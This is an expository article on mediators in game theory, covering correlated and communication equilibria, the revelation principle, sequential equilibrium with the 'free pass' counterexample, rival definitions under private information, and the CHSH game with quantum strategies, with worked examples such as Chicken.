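# Mediators and communication equilibria: how players coordinate with, and without, a trusted third party

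## What a mediator adds to a game

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that exchanges private messages with the players of a game before they act. In the simplest case, it suggests an action to each player separately, without paying or punishing anyone, and each player is free to ignore the suggestion. Its advice can still change the outcome, because suitably correlated suggestions can let players sustain behaviour that they could not sustain by choosing independently. Economists developed the theory from the 1970s on. Cryptographers took it up later, mainly to ask whether the players could get the same outcomes without a third party.

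### Players who choose on their own

A game here consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The players move at the same time. Each can pick one action (a pure strategy) or choose at random among several, with probabilities she sets (a mixed strategy). Each player wants to maximize her own expected payoff, which is the average of her payoffs over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

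*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined what is now called a Nash equilibrium: a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy gives the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he made explicit the underlying assumption that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. A mediator relaxes that assumption without changing the rest of the game.

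The game of Chicken is a good test case. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, speed towards each other, and each can chicken out (C) or dare (D). The payoffs below come from *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, with Alice's payoff first in each cell.

| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice: D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, (D, C) and (C, D). At (D, C), Alice gets 5, the highest payoff in the table, and Bob gets 1, which would drop to 0 if he dared too. At (C, D), the payoffs are reversed. The pair (C, C) gives each driver 4, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 5 by daring instead.

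There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose Bob plays C with probability q. Alice then expects 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q from chickening out and 5q from daring. She is willing to mix only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/2, and the same holds for Bob. So each driver chooses by tossing a private fair coin, each of the four cells comes up a quarter of the time, and each driver expects (4 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.5. The drivers have equal expected payoffs, but they wreck both cars one time in four.

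### A coin that both players can see

Alice and Bob can each expect more than 2.5 if they agree to act on the same coin toss. On heads Alice dares and Bob chickens out, and on tails they swap. Neither driver wants to break the agreement after the toss, because the agreed moves form a Nash equilibrium whichever way the coin lands. They never crash, and each driver's expected payoff is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

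The players could use a biased coin, a die or the weather as a public signal. Once both have seen it, they have the same information and choose independently, so they must play a Nash equilibrium or one of them will deviate. Public signals can therefore achieve only weighted averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs. The set of these averages is the convex hull of the Nash payoffs. In Chicken, it is a triangle with corners at (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.5, 2.5). The two payoffs add up to at most 6 in this triangle, so the best equal split a public signal can achieve is 3 each.

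### Signals that differ from player to player

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, showed how players can reach payoffs outside the triangle. He was mainly interested in players who base their choices on events whose odds they disagree about, such as horse races and elections. He treated correlated signals with agreed odds as a special case, and Rosenthal first used the term "correlated equilibrium" the same year. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies: Back to the roots*, retell one of Aumann's examples. The game has three actions per player and three Nash equilibria, the best of which gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. If each player uses one action when the answer is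 "yes" and another when it is "no", both have an expected payoff of 5, and neither can gain by using the signal differently. A public coin could not achieve this, since an average of Nash payoffs in this game never exceeds 14/3.

The signals in such a scheme could be anything, but restricting them to recommended actions rules out no equilibrium outcomes. If a player finds the same action best after each of several signals, that action is also best on average across them, so a recommendation to take it can replace those signals. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) defines correlated equilibrium in this simpler form, partly because it makes the equilibria easier to calculate.

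The definition runs as follows. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution p that everybody knows, and tells each player only her own part. Consider a player who hears the recommendation a. Let s stand for the actions recommended to everyone else, b for some other action she could take, and u for her payoff. Provided the others obey, she is willing to obey too if, for every b,

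Σ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u(b, s),

where both sums run over all possible s. Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing a turns them into her expected payoffs from obeying and from switching, given what the advice has taught her about the others. There is one such obedience inequality for each player, each recommendation and each alternative. A distribution that satisfies all of them is a correlated equilibrium.

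A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent, so Nash's existence proof guarantees a correlated equilibrium as well. The obedience inequalities are also linear in the probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria much easier to handle than Nash equilibria. Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, draws out the practical benefit: players could communicate in infinitely many ways, yet to find the most that a given player could gain from any of them, it is enough to maximise a linear function over the set of correlated equilibria. (This holds for games in which nobody has private information to begin with.)

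### Checking the advice in Chicken

Suppose the mediator draws (C, C), (C, D) or (D, C) with probability 1/3 each, and never (D, D). Two drivers with two actions each give four obedience inequalities. In the table, p(CD) is the probability that Alice hears C and Bob hears D.

| Advice | Obeying pays at least as much as switching | Simplified | In this draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice hears C | 4p(CC) + 1p(CD) ≥ 5p(CC) + 0p(CD) | p(CD) ≥ p(CC) | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 |
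| Alice hears D | 5p(DC) + 0p(DD) ≥ 4p(DC) + 1p(DD) | p(DC) ≥ p(DD) | 1/3 ≥ 0 |
| Bob hears C | 4p(CC) + 1p(DC) ≥ 5p(CC) + 0p(DC) | p(DC) ≥ p(CC) | 1/3 ≥ 1/3 |
| Bob hears D | 5p(CD) + 0p(DD) ≥ 4p(CD) + 1p(DD) | p(CD) ≥ p(DD) | 1/3 ≥ 0 |

All four inequalities hold, and each driver expects (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3, or about 3.33. The two payoffs add up to 20/3, which is more than 6, so the outcome lies outside the triangle that public signals can reach. No advice can produce a higher total in this game. The expected payoffs always sum to 6 + 2p(CC) − 6p(DD), and the inequalities require p(CC) to be no greater than the probability of either lopsided pair, so it is at most 1/3.

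The scheme works only because a driver who hears C doesn't know what the other driver heard. When Alice hears D, she knows that Bob heard C, so she dares and gets 5. When she hears C, Bob is equally likely to have heard C or D. Chickening out then gives her an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and daring gives her (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so she has no reason to disobey. If the mediator announced both recommendations, Alice would know on hearing (C, C) that Bob was about to chicken out, and she would dare. Bob would reason the same way about her, so the drivers would no longer play (C, C), the outcome that lifts their payoffs above 3.

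The mediator can remove Alice's indifference on hearing C by lowering the probability of (C, C) to 0.30 and raising the lopsided pairs to 0.35 each. Obeying then gives a strictly higher expected payoff than switching after every recommendation, and each driver's overall expected payoff falls only slightly, to 3.3. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that observed human and AI play does not satisfy every obedience inequality exactly, and they propose a looser equilibrium concept that allows some slack in each inequality.

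### Where advice does not help

In many games, an adviser cannot help the players. Aumann gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defected alone, each player would get 3 on average. But a player told to cooperate does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the advice fails, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, correlation cannot raise either player's payoff. Forges and Ray also point to Liu's 1996 proof that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium in a standard economic model where firms choose quantities, demand is linear and each firm's cost per unit is constant.

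Correlated equilibrium can also be justified without a mediator. Aumann showed in 1987 that if it is common knowledge that every player maximises her expected payoff given what she knows, and if all players start from the same probabilities, then their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. The linked signals can be any information the players happen to have. The result depends mostly on the assumption of shared starting probabilities. Aumann gives an example without it, a zero-sum game in which each player expects to win 3 from the other. A mediator with published and trusted odds helps players agree on probabilities, at least those of its own draw.

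### What a third party may be able to do

The word "mediator" covers third parties with different powers. The mediator in Chicken only sends signals and is usually called a correlation device. Signals are enough there because each driver knows everything about the situation except what the other will do. When players have private information, such as their costs or preferences, a mediator may also collect reports from them before it advises, and the outcomes it can then sustain are called communication equilibria. A third party may even make the players' moves for them, if they let it. In one game that Forges and Ray take from Moulin and Vial, no advice can get the players more than 3 each, but a device that plays for both gets them 4 each.

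Players need to put a good deal of trust even in a mediator who can only send signals. They have to believe that the draw follows the announced odds and that the recommendations stay private. Gerardi argues that a machine would still need an impartial programmer, since the players would program it in their own interest. In Chicken, for example, if Alice secretly set the machine to draw (D, C) every time, she would collect 5. Bob would be told to play C and, believing the published odds, would have no reason to disobey.

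### Doing without the third party

Many situations have no mediator. A buyer and a seller, for example, may haggle directly, with nobody filtering their messages. Game theorists call this kind of conversation cheap talk. The messages bind nobody, cannot be verified, and affect payoffs only through what the players do afterwards. Adding a round of talk before a game creates a larger game with its own equilibria, and we can compare their outcomes with what a mediator could achieve.

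As Dodis and colleagues point out, a mediator can simulate the players' whole conversation and then tell each player the action she would have ended up with, so talk never reaches a payoff that a mediator could not. Matching a mediator through talk is harder. Suppose Alice draws the pair of recommendations and phones Bob with his half. She then knows both halves and will dare whenever the draw is (C, C). If they make the draw together in the open, they have a public coin and are back in the triangle, at 3 each. To earn 10/3, they would need a conversation that picks one of the three pairs with the right probabilities and tells each driver her own action but no more about the other's than the mediator's advice would have revealed. Whether players can hold such a conversation depends on how many of them there are, the limits of their computing power, and whether they have physical aids such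 as sealed envelopes.

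## Communication equilibrium: mediators that ask before they advise

In Chicken, the mediator has nothing to ask, because both drivers already know every payoff. In many other games, a player has private information that matters to the others, called her type. Game theorists usually assume that all players agree on how likely each combination of types is. The mediator could give better advice if it knew the types, but it has to learn them from players who may gain by lying.

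Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, analysed mediators that ask before they advise in games where the players act once. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, and Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, extended the idea to games with several stages. Forges described this as gradually widening what the rules of a game allow, first to communication before play and then to communication during it. An outcome is a communication equilibrium if a mediator can bring it about with players who willingly report their types truthfully and follow the advice.

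### A game with two types on each side

*Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) gives a game small enough to check by hand. Alice chooses a, b or c. Bob takes no action, but his type affects both players' payoffs. Alice is type 1 or type 2, and Bob is type X or type Y. Types 2 and Y never occur together, and the other three combinations are equally likely, so Alice knows that Bob is type X whenever she is type 2. Alice's payoff comes first in each pair.

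| | Alice plays a | Alice plays b | Alice plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice is type 1, Bob is X** | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Alice is type 1, Bob is Y** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice is type 2, Bob is X** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Without communication, Alice plays b as type 2 and gets 1. As type 1 she doesn't know whether Bob is X or Y, and both a and c give her 1/2 on average. Her overall expected payoff is therefore 2/3. Bob can't help by simply telling her his type. When Alice is type 1, both types of Bob like c best, so Bob would say "Y" whatever his type.

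A mediator now asks both players for their types and then advises Alice. It recommends a after the reports (1, X), c after (1, Y) and b after (2, X). It also recommends a after (2, Y), a pair of reports that cannot both be true.

If Bob is honest, Alice always gets 1, her highest possible payoff in this game, so she has no reason to lie or disobey. Bob of type Y knows that Alice is type 1, and he gets 1 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. Bob of type X is equally likely to face either type of Alice. Telling the truth earns him 0 or 1, and claiming to be Y earns him 2 or −1. Both average 1/2, so he is willing to be honest. The possible payoff of −1 keeps him honest, and it results from advice that Alice hears only if somebody lies.

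### Lying and disobeying together

This mediator is canonical, meaning that it hears only reports of private information and sends only recommended actions. Checking separately that nobody gains by lying and that nobody gains by disobeying is not enough to show that a canonical mediator's rule is a communication equilibrium.

Suppose the mediator treats Bob a little better by tossing a fair coin between a and c after the reports (1, X). Bob of type X now strictly prefers to tell the truth, which earns him 1 on average, compared with 1/2 for lying. Alice of type 1 gets 3/4 if she reports honestly and obeys. She gets less if she reports honestly and disobeys, and −1/2 if she claims to be type 2 and obeys. But she can also claim to be type 2 and use the advice only to learn Bob's type. If she hears b, Bob must be X and she plays a; if she hears a, Bob must be Y and she plays c. This double deviation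 earns her 1 every time, so the new rule fails.

The general condition has to cover such combinations. Take a player whose true type is t. Let w stand for the other players' types and p(w | t) for how likely she thinks they are. Let μ(a, s | r, w) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to her and s to the others when she reports r and they report w. Finally, let δ be any plan that says which action she will take after each recommendation. She is willing to be honest and obedient if, for every false report r and every plan δ,

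Σ p(w | t) · μ(a, s | t, w) · u(a, s; t, w) ≥ Σ p(w | t) · μ(a, s | r, w) · u(δ(a), s; t, w),

where both sums run over all w, a and s. The same must hold when r equals t, which gives the obedience inequalities of the previous section with types added. If δ means "do as told", the condition rules out lying alone. A rule μ that satisfies the inequality for every player and every type is a communication equilibrium.

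These inequalities are all linear in the rule μ, just as those for correlated equilibrium were linear in the distribution p. Finding the mediator that maximises a linear objective, such as the players' total expected payoff, is therefore a linear programme.

Restricting the programme for Alice and Bob to two variables shows how the constraints interact. Let y be the probability that the mediator recommends c rather than a after (1, X), and x the probability that it recommends a rather than b after (2, Y). Bob of type X expects (2y + 1)/2 from the truth and (3 − 2x)/2 from a lie, so his honesty requires x + y ≥ 1. Alice of type 1 expects 1 − y/2 from honest obedience and (1 + x)/2 from the double deviation, so her honest obedience requires x + y ≤ 1. Both conditions hold only if x + y = 1. Alice then expects (3 − y)/3 over the whole game and Bob expects (2 + 2y)/3. A mediator working for Alice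 sets y = 0, which gives her 1. A mediator maximising the total sets y = 1, which gives Alice 2/3 and Bob 4/3.

### Why honest reports and plain advice are enough

Besides asking for types and recommending actions, a mediator could run several rounds of questions, pass on coded hints or let some players overhear others. The revelation principle shows that none of this enlarges the set of outcomes, as long as the players only need to be in a Nash equilibrium. The proof starts with any communication system and any equilibrium of the game played with it. In that equilibrium, each player has one rule for turning her type into messages and another for turning the messages she receives into an action. We can then build a canonical mediator as follows.

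1. Each player reports a type to the new mediator.
2. For each player, the mediator works out what a player of the reported type would have sent to the old system, and randomises wherever she would have randomised.
3. It feeds these messages into a simulation of the old system and collects the replies.
4. It works out which action each player would have taken after her reply and recommends that action to her, with no further explanation.

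If everybody is honest and obedient, every combination of types leads to the same distribution of actions as before. To see that nobody wants to deviate, suppose Alice gains by reporting a false type r and then following some plan δ. Under the old system, she could have sent the messages of a player of type r, worked out which action that player would have taken after the reply, and applied δ to it. The others would have behaved as they do now, so she would have made the same gain. But the old strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain exists.

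*The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) describes the simulation as giving each player a personal mediator. A player has no reason to mislead a personal mediator who acts exactly as she would. Once the personal mediators merge with the central mediator, she has fewer ways to cheat than before, because she no longer chooses the messages sent to the central mediator or reads its replies.

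Nobody can search through every possible communication system, but the principle lets a modeller solve one linear programme and know that no other system would do better. The drawback is that the canonical mediator learns everybody's private information, including details that the system it replaces might never have collected.

### Games with several stages

In a game with several stages, players learn things and act more than once, and a mediator can speak to them each time. In a typical period, the players observe new information and report to the mediator, who sends each of them a private message before they act. With a canonical mediator, each player reports the action she took in the last period and her new information. The mediator replies only with a recommended action for the current period, which may depend on all players' reports so far. Forges showed that the revelation principle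 still holds for Nash equilibrium in these games. The proof uses the same simulation in each period.

Nash equilibrium is a weak requirement here, though, because it puts no limits on what players do in situations that should never arise. In the game of Alice and Bob, Bob of type X tells the truth only because a lie might lead Alice of type 2 to play a. But Alice of type 2 knows that Bob is X. If the mediator told her to play a, she would get −1 by obeying and 1 by playing b, so she would play b. Bob could therefore claim to be Y and expect 3/2 rather than 1/2.

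Economists therefore prefer sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires every player to act optimally and hold sensible beliefs at every point, including points that the equilibrium never reaches. To derive these beliefs, theorists suppose that players "tremble", making every possible mistake with some tiny probability. They then apply Bayes' rule and take the limit of the resulting beliefs as the probabilities of the mistakes shrink to zero. These probabilities can shrink at different speeds, so the theorist has some freedom in choosing what a surprised player believes.

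Myerson's 1986 paper adapted this idea to mediated games. In his sequential communication equilibrium, no player ever expects to gain by manipulating her reports or actions, even after an event of probability zero. He characterised these equilibria using what he called codominated actions. In a game with a single stage, a set of actions is codominated if any scheme that sometimes recommends them gives at least one player a reason to disobey one of those recommendations. An action is codominated if it is worse than some alternative in every case, or if it would be worth taking only if an opponent played such an action, and this reasoning can be repeated. In a game with several stages, an action is codominated if it can't be justified by any belief that is consistent with what the player knows and with her opponents avoiding codominated actions later.

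Myerson proved that a communication equilibrium is sequential in his sense exactly when it never uses codominated actions. This makes the calculation manageable, because the modeller can work backwards from the last period to find the codominated actions, delete them, and solve the usual linear inequalities for the remaining game.

For Alice of type 2, both a and c are codominated, because b gives her more against the only Bob she can meet. Deleting a forces x = 0 in the programme above, so y = 1 because x + y = 1. Alice of type 1 therefore always plays c, and Alice's expected payoff falls to 2/3, which is what she gets with no mediator. Gerardi and Myerson show that no communication scheme can enlarge the set of outcomes in this game if the players are sequentially rational. The example depends on the fact that one combination of types never occurs. If every combination is possible, every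 recommendation an honest player can receive has positive probability in equilibrium, and the ordinary constraints already make her willing to obey it.

### The free pass

Until recently it was unclear whether the revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that many economists cited Myerson's 1986 paper and considered only canonical mediators, without quite claiming that this restriction lost nothing. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that, in general, it does lose something.

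The counterexample has two players and a mediator who can also act. Player 1 chooses A, B or C and then observes a signal, n or p, with equal probability. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 2 and the mediator learn only whether the two choices differ, and player 2 decides whether to punish player 1. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if player 2 punishes her, and loses 3 if she chose C. Punishing lowers player 2's payoff by 1, except when player 1 chose C and saw p, in which case it leaves his payoff unchanged.

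The mediator plans to toss a coin to pick A or B, tell player 1 the result, and choose the same action itself. If player 1's choice differs from the mediator's, it tells player 2 to punish. Player 1 would gain 1 from a mismatch but lose 1 from the punishment, so she has no reason to disobey. The threat is credible only if player 2, when told to punish, is certain that player 1 picked C and saw p.

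A canonical mediator cannot give him that certainty. It can never recommend C, because player 1 would not obey. So if she picks C, she does so by mistake, and she may then be punished. She will report whichever signal makes punishment less likely. For her to report honestly after both signals, the mediator must recommend punishment equally often after n and after p. Player 2 then thinks p is at most as likely as n, and he refuses to punish. Without the threat, player 1 can toss her own coin between A and B and expect 1/2, more than the 0 she gets under the plan.

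Sugaya and Wolitzky repair the plan by adding one message, a "free pass", which means that the mediator will disregard player 1's later reports and will not have her punished. A player with a free pass loses nothing by reporting honestly, even if she picked C. The mediator never issues a pass in equilibrium, but it may do so by mistake, and player 2 can allow for that possibility.

The trembles vanish at different speeds. Let k be a large number. The mediator issues a free pass by mistake with probability 1/k, a player with a pass picks C by mistake with probability 1/k, and after an honest report of C and p the mediator breaks its promise with probability 1/k. This chain of mistakes has a probability of the order of 1/k³, while a player without a pass makes any given mistake with probability 1/k⁴. As k grows, a player 2 who sees a mismatch and hears "punish" becomes certain that the free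 pass explains it. He then believes that player 1 picked C and saw p, so he is willing to punish, and this threat deters player 1 from deviating.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some communication system can produce a given outcome in sequential equilibrium if and only if the outcome arises in a canonical Nash equilibrium in which players never take codominated actions. Myerson's procedure therefore still gives the right set of outcomes, though the mediator may need one extra message per player in each period to produce some of them. The full principle holds without the extra message for conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a somewhat looser version of sequential rationality.

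There are also important settings in which canonical mediators are enough for sequential equilibrium itself:

| Setting | What defines it | Do Nash and sequential equilibrium give the same outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable deviations | No player can be certain that another has deviated | Yes |
| Single agent | The mediator deals with one player only | Yes |
| Social learning | Each player moves once and cares only about her own action and the state of the world | Yes |
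| Pure adverse selection | Players only report, and the mediator decides the outcome | Yes |
| Pure moral hazard | Payoffs add up over periods, and signals affect no payoffs and depend only on the latest actions | Not always |

The problem arises only in games with several players and several stages in which people both hold private information and choose their own actions. Designing information for groups over time involves all these features, and *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) also studies it. A 2019 working version of *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) gives the example of a system that encourages commuters to try different routes. A canonical mediator is enough if each commuter travels once and does not affect the others, but it may not be if they travel repeatedly and hold each other up in traffic.

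### Mediators that never make mistakes

The free pass works because player 2 can attribute a surprise to a mediator error. If everyone knows that the mediator never makes errors, a surprised player can attribute the surprise only to the other players. Gerardi and Myerson had studied this stricter case for games in which the players act once.

They found that canonical mediators can then be insufficient even in a single-stage game. In one of their examples, player 1 should obey recommendations to play a or b, although she can receive either only after player 2 has lied. The mediator chooses between the two by tossing a coin, so she learns nothing from which one she hears. But a is optimal only if she thinks that player 2 is of a particular type with probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and b only if that probability is between 1/9 and 1/3, so no single belief justifies both. The problem is solved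 by giving player 2 two extra messages that he never uses in equilibrium. Because he could send them by mistake, player 1 can assign that type a probability of 3/4 after hearing a and 1/4 after hearing b.

With three or more players, extra messages can always make up for a mediator that never slips. Gerardi and Myerson have each player report a number along with her type. Everybody is supposed to say 1, and a higher number selects one of several alternative rules. The mediator uses the rule for the second-highest number, so no player can change the rule alone. A player who hears a surprising recommendation can believe that two others reported their types honestly but said the wrong number. These slips produce the same beliefs as slips by the mediator would, so every sequential communication equilibrium remains achievable.

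This does not work with two players, since each has only one opponent to blame. Gerardi and Myerson construct a two-player game in which player 1 gets her highest payoff in every situation if the mediator can make mistakes, and no error-free mediator can achieve this. They suggest that allowing for mediator mistakes is simpler in most applications. For a real device, that choice is an assumption about what its users would think if it gave them strange advice.

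### When a player chooses the mediator

So far, the mediator has followed a rule that no player chose. In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) ask what happens if one player, the principal, chooses the rule after learning her own type. The principal might be a platform operator or the head of an organisation. Her choice can reveal something about her type, and she will reject a mediator that leaves her worse off than she would be without communication.

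This can matter even without private information. One of their examples is a game with a single Nash equilibrium, which pays each player 4, and a correlated equilibrium that pays each player only 3. A principal would switch off a mediator that implements the correlated equilibrium and get 4 instead of 3.

With private information, the comparison depends on what the others would conclude from the principal's silence. Koessler and Skreta prove that a communication equilibrium survives the principal's choice if and only if, for some belief about her type, the game without communication has an equilibrium that gives no type of principal more than the mediator does. The proof is short because players can always ignore advice. If the principal proposes another device, they can send it meaningless reports, disregard its messages and play that equilibrium.

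The condition can exclude the mediator that a principal would have chosen before learning her type. In another of their examples, a principal deals with three agents who are deciding whether to adopt a technology. She is type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 otherwise. The best mediator on average gives type 1 an expected payoff of 1 and type 2 a payoff of 0, for an average of 3/4. Silence, with the agents' beliefs unchanged, gives the two types 0 and 1, for an average of 1/4. The condition still excludes the better mediator, because one type of principal would rather do without it whichever way silence shifts the agents' beliefs. If they think type 2 is more likely, the first agent adopts, and type 1 gets 3 instead of 1. If they think type 1 is more likely, he refuses, and type 2 gets 1 instead of 0.

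In other settings, the principal's choice of mediator does not rule out any equilibria. In peace negotiations, for example, war may be the worst outcome for every type of principal and also an equilibrium if talks fail, so every type does at least as well with any mediator as it would if talks failed. Koessler and Skreta assume that players cannot communicate outside the device the principal picks, which is more plausible on a platform that controls its users' messages than among people who can phone each other.

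## Rival definitions of correlated equilibrium under private information

Communication equilibrium is only one way to extend Aumann's idea to players with private information. One definition was enough in Chicken because the players had no types. When players do have types, a definition must specify whether the mediator already knows them, learns them from the players' reports or never learns them. It must also specify how much the mediator's advice to a player may reveal about the other players' types. Different choices lead to different sets of equilibrium outcomes.

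### Forges's five definitions

Forges (1993) compared the main definitions in *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information*. Four can be described by what a mediator knows and does.

| Definition | What the mediator knows about types | What it sends each player | What must not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic form correlated equilibrium** | Nothing | A plan with one action for each type she could be | Departing from the plan, whatever her type |
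| **Agent normal form correlated equilibrium** | Nothing when it draws the plans | Only the action planned for her actual type | Taking another action |
| **Communication equilibrium** | What the players report | A recommended action | Lying, disobeying, or both together |
| **Bayesian solution** | Every player's true type | A recommended action | Taking another action |

In the agent normal form, each type of a player is a separate agent with its own message. Myerson found this unnatural, because the mediator doesn't know a player's type and yet keeps her from reading the advice meant for her other types. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (Milchtaich, 2014) reports Cotter's 1994 reply that a mediator could hand out a sheet with different instructions in English and French to people who each read only one of the languages.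 The mediator could also draw the plans first and find out the player's type just before sending her message.

The fifth definition, which Forges calls a universal Bayesian approach, starts from the players' beliefs rather than from a mediator. These include each player's beliefs about the situation, her beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. The definition describes what rational players with such beliefs could do.

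In 1987, Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from rationality and a common prior. Forges extended this result to games with private information, proving that the corresponding solution is the agent normal form correlated equilibrium if the types are part of one fixed game.

### Which definitions allow more

Every strategic form outcome is also an agent normal form outcome, since a player who is willing to follow a plan after reading all of it is also willing to follow it when she sees only the action it gives for her type. It is also a communication equilibrium outcome, because players have no reason to lie to a mediator that draws the plans without regard to their reports. A mediator that knows all the types can imitate any of the other mediators, so the Bayesian solutions include the outcomes of all three other mediated definitions.

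The agent normal form and communication equilibrium each allow outcomes that the other excludes. Milchtaich shows one direction of this with a simple game. Two players each choose L or R, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is equally likely to be type "plus" or type "minus", but her type doesn't affect payoffs. Player 2 has only one type. A mediator tosses two coins, each with sides marked L and R. Player 2 and the plus type see the first coin, the minus type sees the second, and everyone plays what they see. The plus type always matches player 2 and gets 1, while the minus type matches half the time and gets 1/2 on average. The minus type can't do better because her coin tells her nothing about player 2's choice.

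This is an agent normal form equilibrium but not a communication equilibrium, because a minus type who had to report her type would claim to be plus. It is not a strategic form equilibrium either, because if player 1 received a whole plan, the minus type would see the recommendation for the plus type and follow it instead.

Having to ask players for their types can also prevent a mediator from implementing some Bayesian solutions. In a game that Milchtaich takes from Gerardi, players 1 and 2 have private information and only player 3 has a real choice to make. There are four ways for player 3 to choose an optimal action for every combination of types that can occur, and a mediator that knows the types can implement any of them. If the mediator has to ask players 1 and 2 for their types, it can implement only one of the four. It must also toss a fair coin between two actions when they report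 a combination of types that cannot occur, which a mediator that knew the types would not need to do. If the coin favoured either action, one of the two players would gain by lying.

### The exclusive-or game

One small game separates several of these definitions. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2016), in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*, analyse it under the name CHSH, after the four physicists who introduced it. Alice receives a private bit x and Bob a private bit y, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. Both win 1 if

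a XOR b = x AND y,

and otherwise both get 0. In other words, their answers must agree, except that they must differ when x and y are both 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob fix their answers in advance. Write a₀ and a₁ for Alice's answers when her bit is 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. To win every time, they need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the inequality. Any pair of plans therefore loses for at least one of the four equally likely combinations of bits and wins at most 75% of the time. The players can reach 75% by always answering 0. A correlation device that doesn't know the bits can only choose at random among such pairs of plans, so it can't beat 75% either. This limit applies to both the strategic form and the agent normal form.

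A mediator that hears the bits can make the players win every time. Neither player then has a reason to lie or disobey, because both already get the highest possible payoff. The mediator can also avoid revealing either player's bit to the other. It tosses a fair coin to choose Alice's answer, then gives Bob the same answer, or the opposite one if both bits are 1. Each player hears 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the other's bit is, so the advice reveals nothing about it. Without the coin, the mediator could always recommend 0 to Alice and recommend 1 to Bob only when both bits are 1, but Bob would then learn that Alice's bit is 1 whenever he heard 1.

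Advice of this kind is belief-invariant, meaning it leaves a player's beliefs about the others' types unchanged. In the notation of the previous section, this requires the sum of μ(a, s | t, w) over all s to be the same for every w. With three or more players, Auletta and colleagues also require that no group can learn anything about the remaining players' types by pooling its messages.

Forges (1993) suggested that belief invariance characterises the agent normal form outcomes, but the exclusive-or game is a counterexample. The coin-tossing mediator reveals nothing about either player's bit to the other, yet it has to use both bits. Forges (2006), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited*, corrected the mistake. The belief-invariant Bayesian solution is now a separate definition, which allows more outcomes than the agent normal form and fewer than the Bayesian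 solution. Auletta and colleagues use a stricter version in which players must also be willing to report their types honestly, so every belief-invariant equilibrium in their sense is a communication equilibrium. The two-coin outcome in Milchtaich's matching game is belief-invariant but doesn't meet this stricter definition.

A mediator that hears the bits keeps its advantage even when Alice and Bob want different things. Auletta and colleagues describe a variant by Pappa and co-authors in which Alice prefers that both answer 0 and Bob prefers that both answer 1. If they always answer 0, Alice's expected payoff is 3/4 and Bob's is 3/8. If a shared coin decides whether both answer 0 or both answer 1, each expects 9/16. With the belief-invariant mediator, each expects 3/4.

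### What entangled particles can replace

Alice and Bob can also beat 75% without telling anyone their bits if they share a pair of entangled particles. Measurements of entangled particles are correlated even when the particles are far apart. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one photon from an entangled pair and measure its polarisation at an angle of their choice, getting 0 or 1. For a suitably prepared pair, their results agree with probability cos² d, where d is the difference between the two angles.

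Alice measures at 0° if x = 0 and at 45° if x = 1. Bob measures at 22.5° if y = 0 and at −22.5° if y = 1. Each gives the measurement result as their answer. Unless both bits are 1, the angles differ by 22.5° and the answers agree with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854. If both bits are 1, the angles differ by 67.5° and the answers disagree with probability 1 − cos² 67.5°, also about 0.854. Alice and Bob therefore win about 85% of the time whatever their bits are. The mathematician Boris Tsirelson showed in 1980 that no quantum strategy can do better in this game, so the players still need a mediator that hears the bits to win every time.

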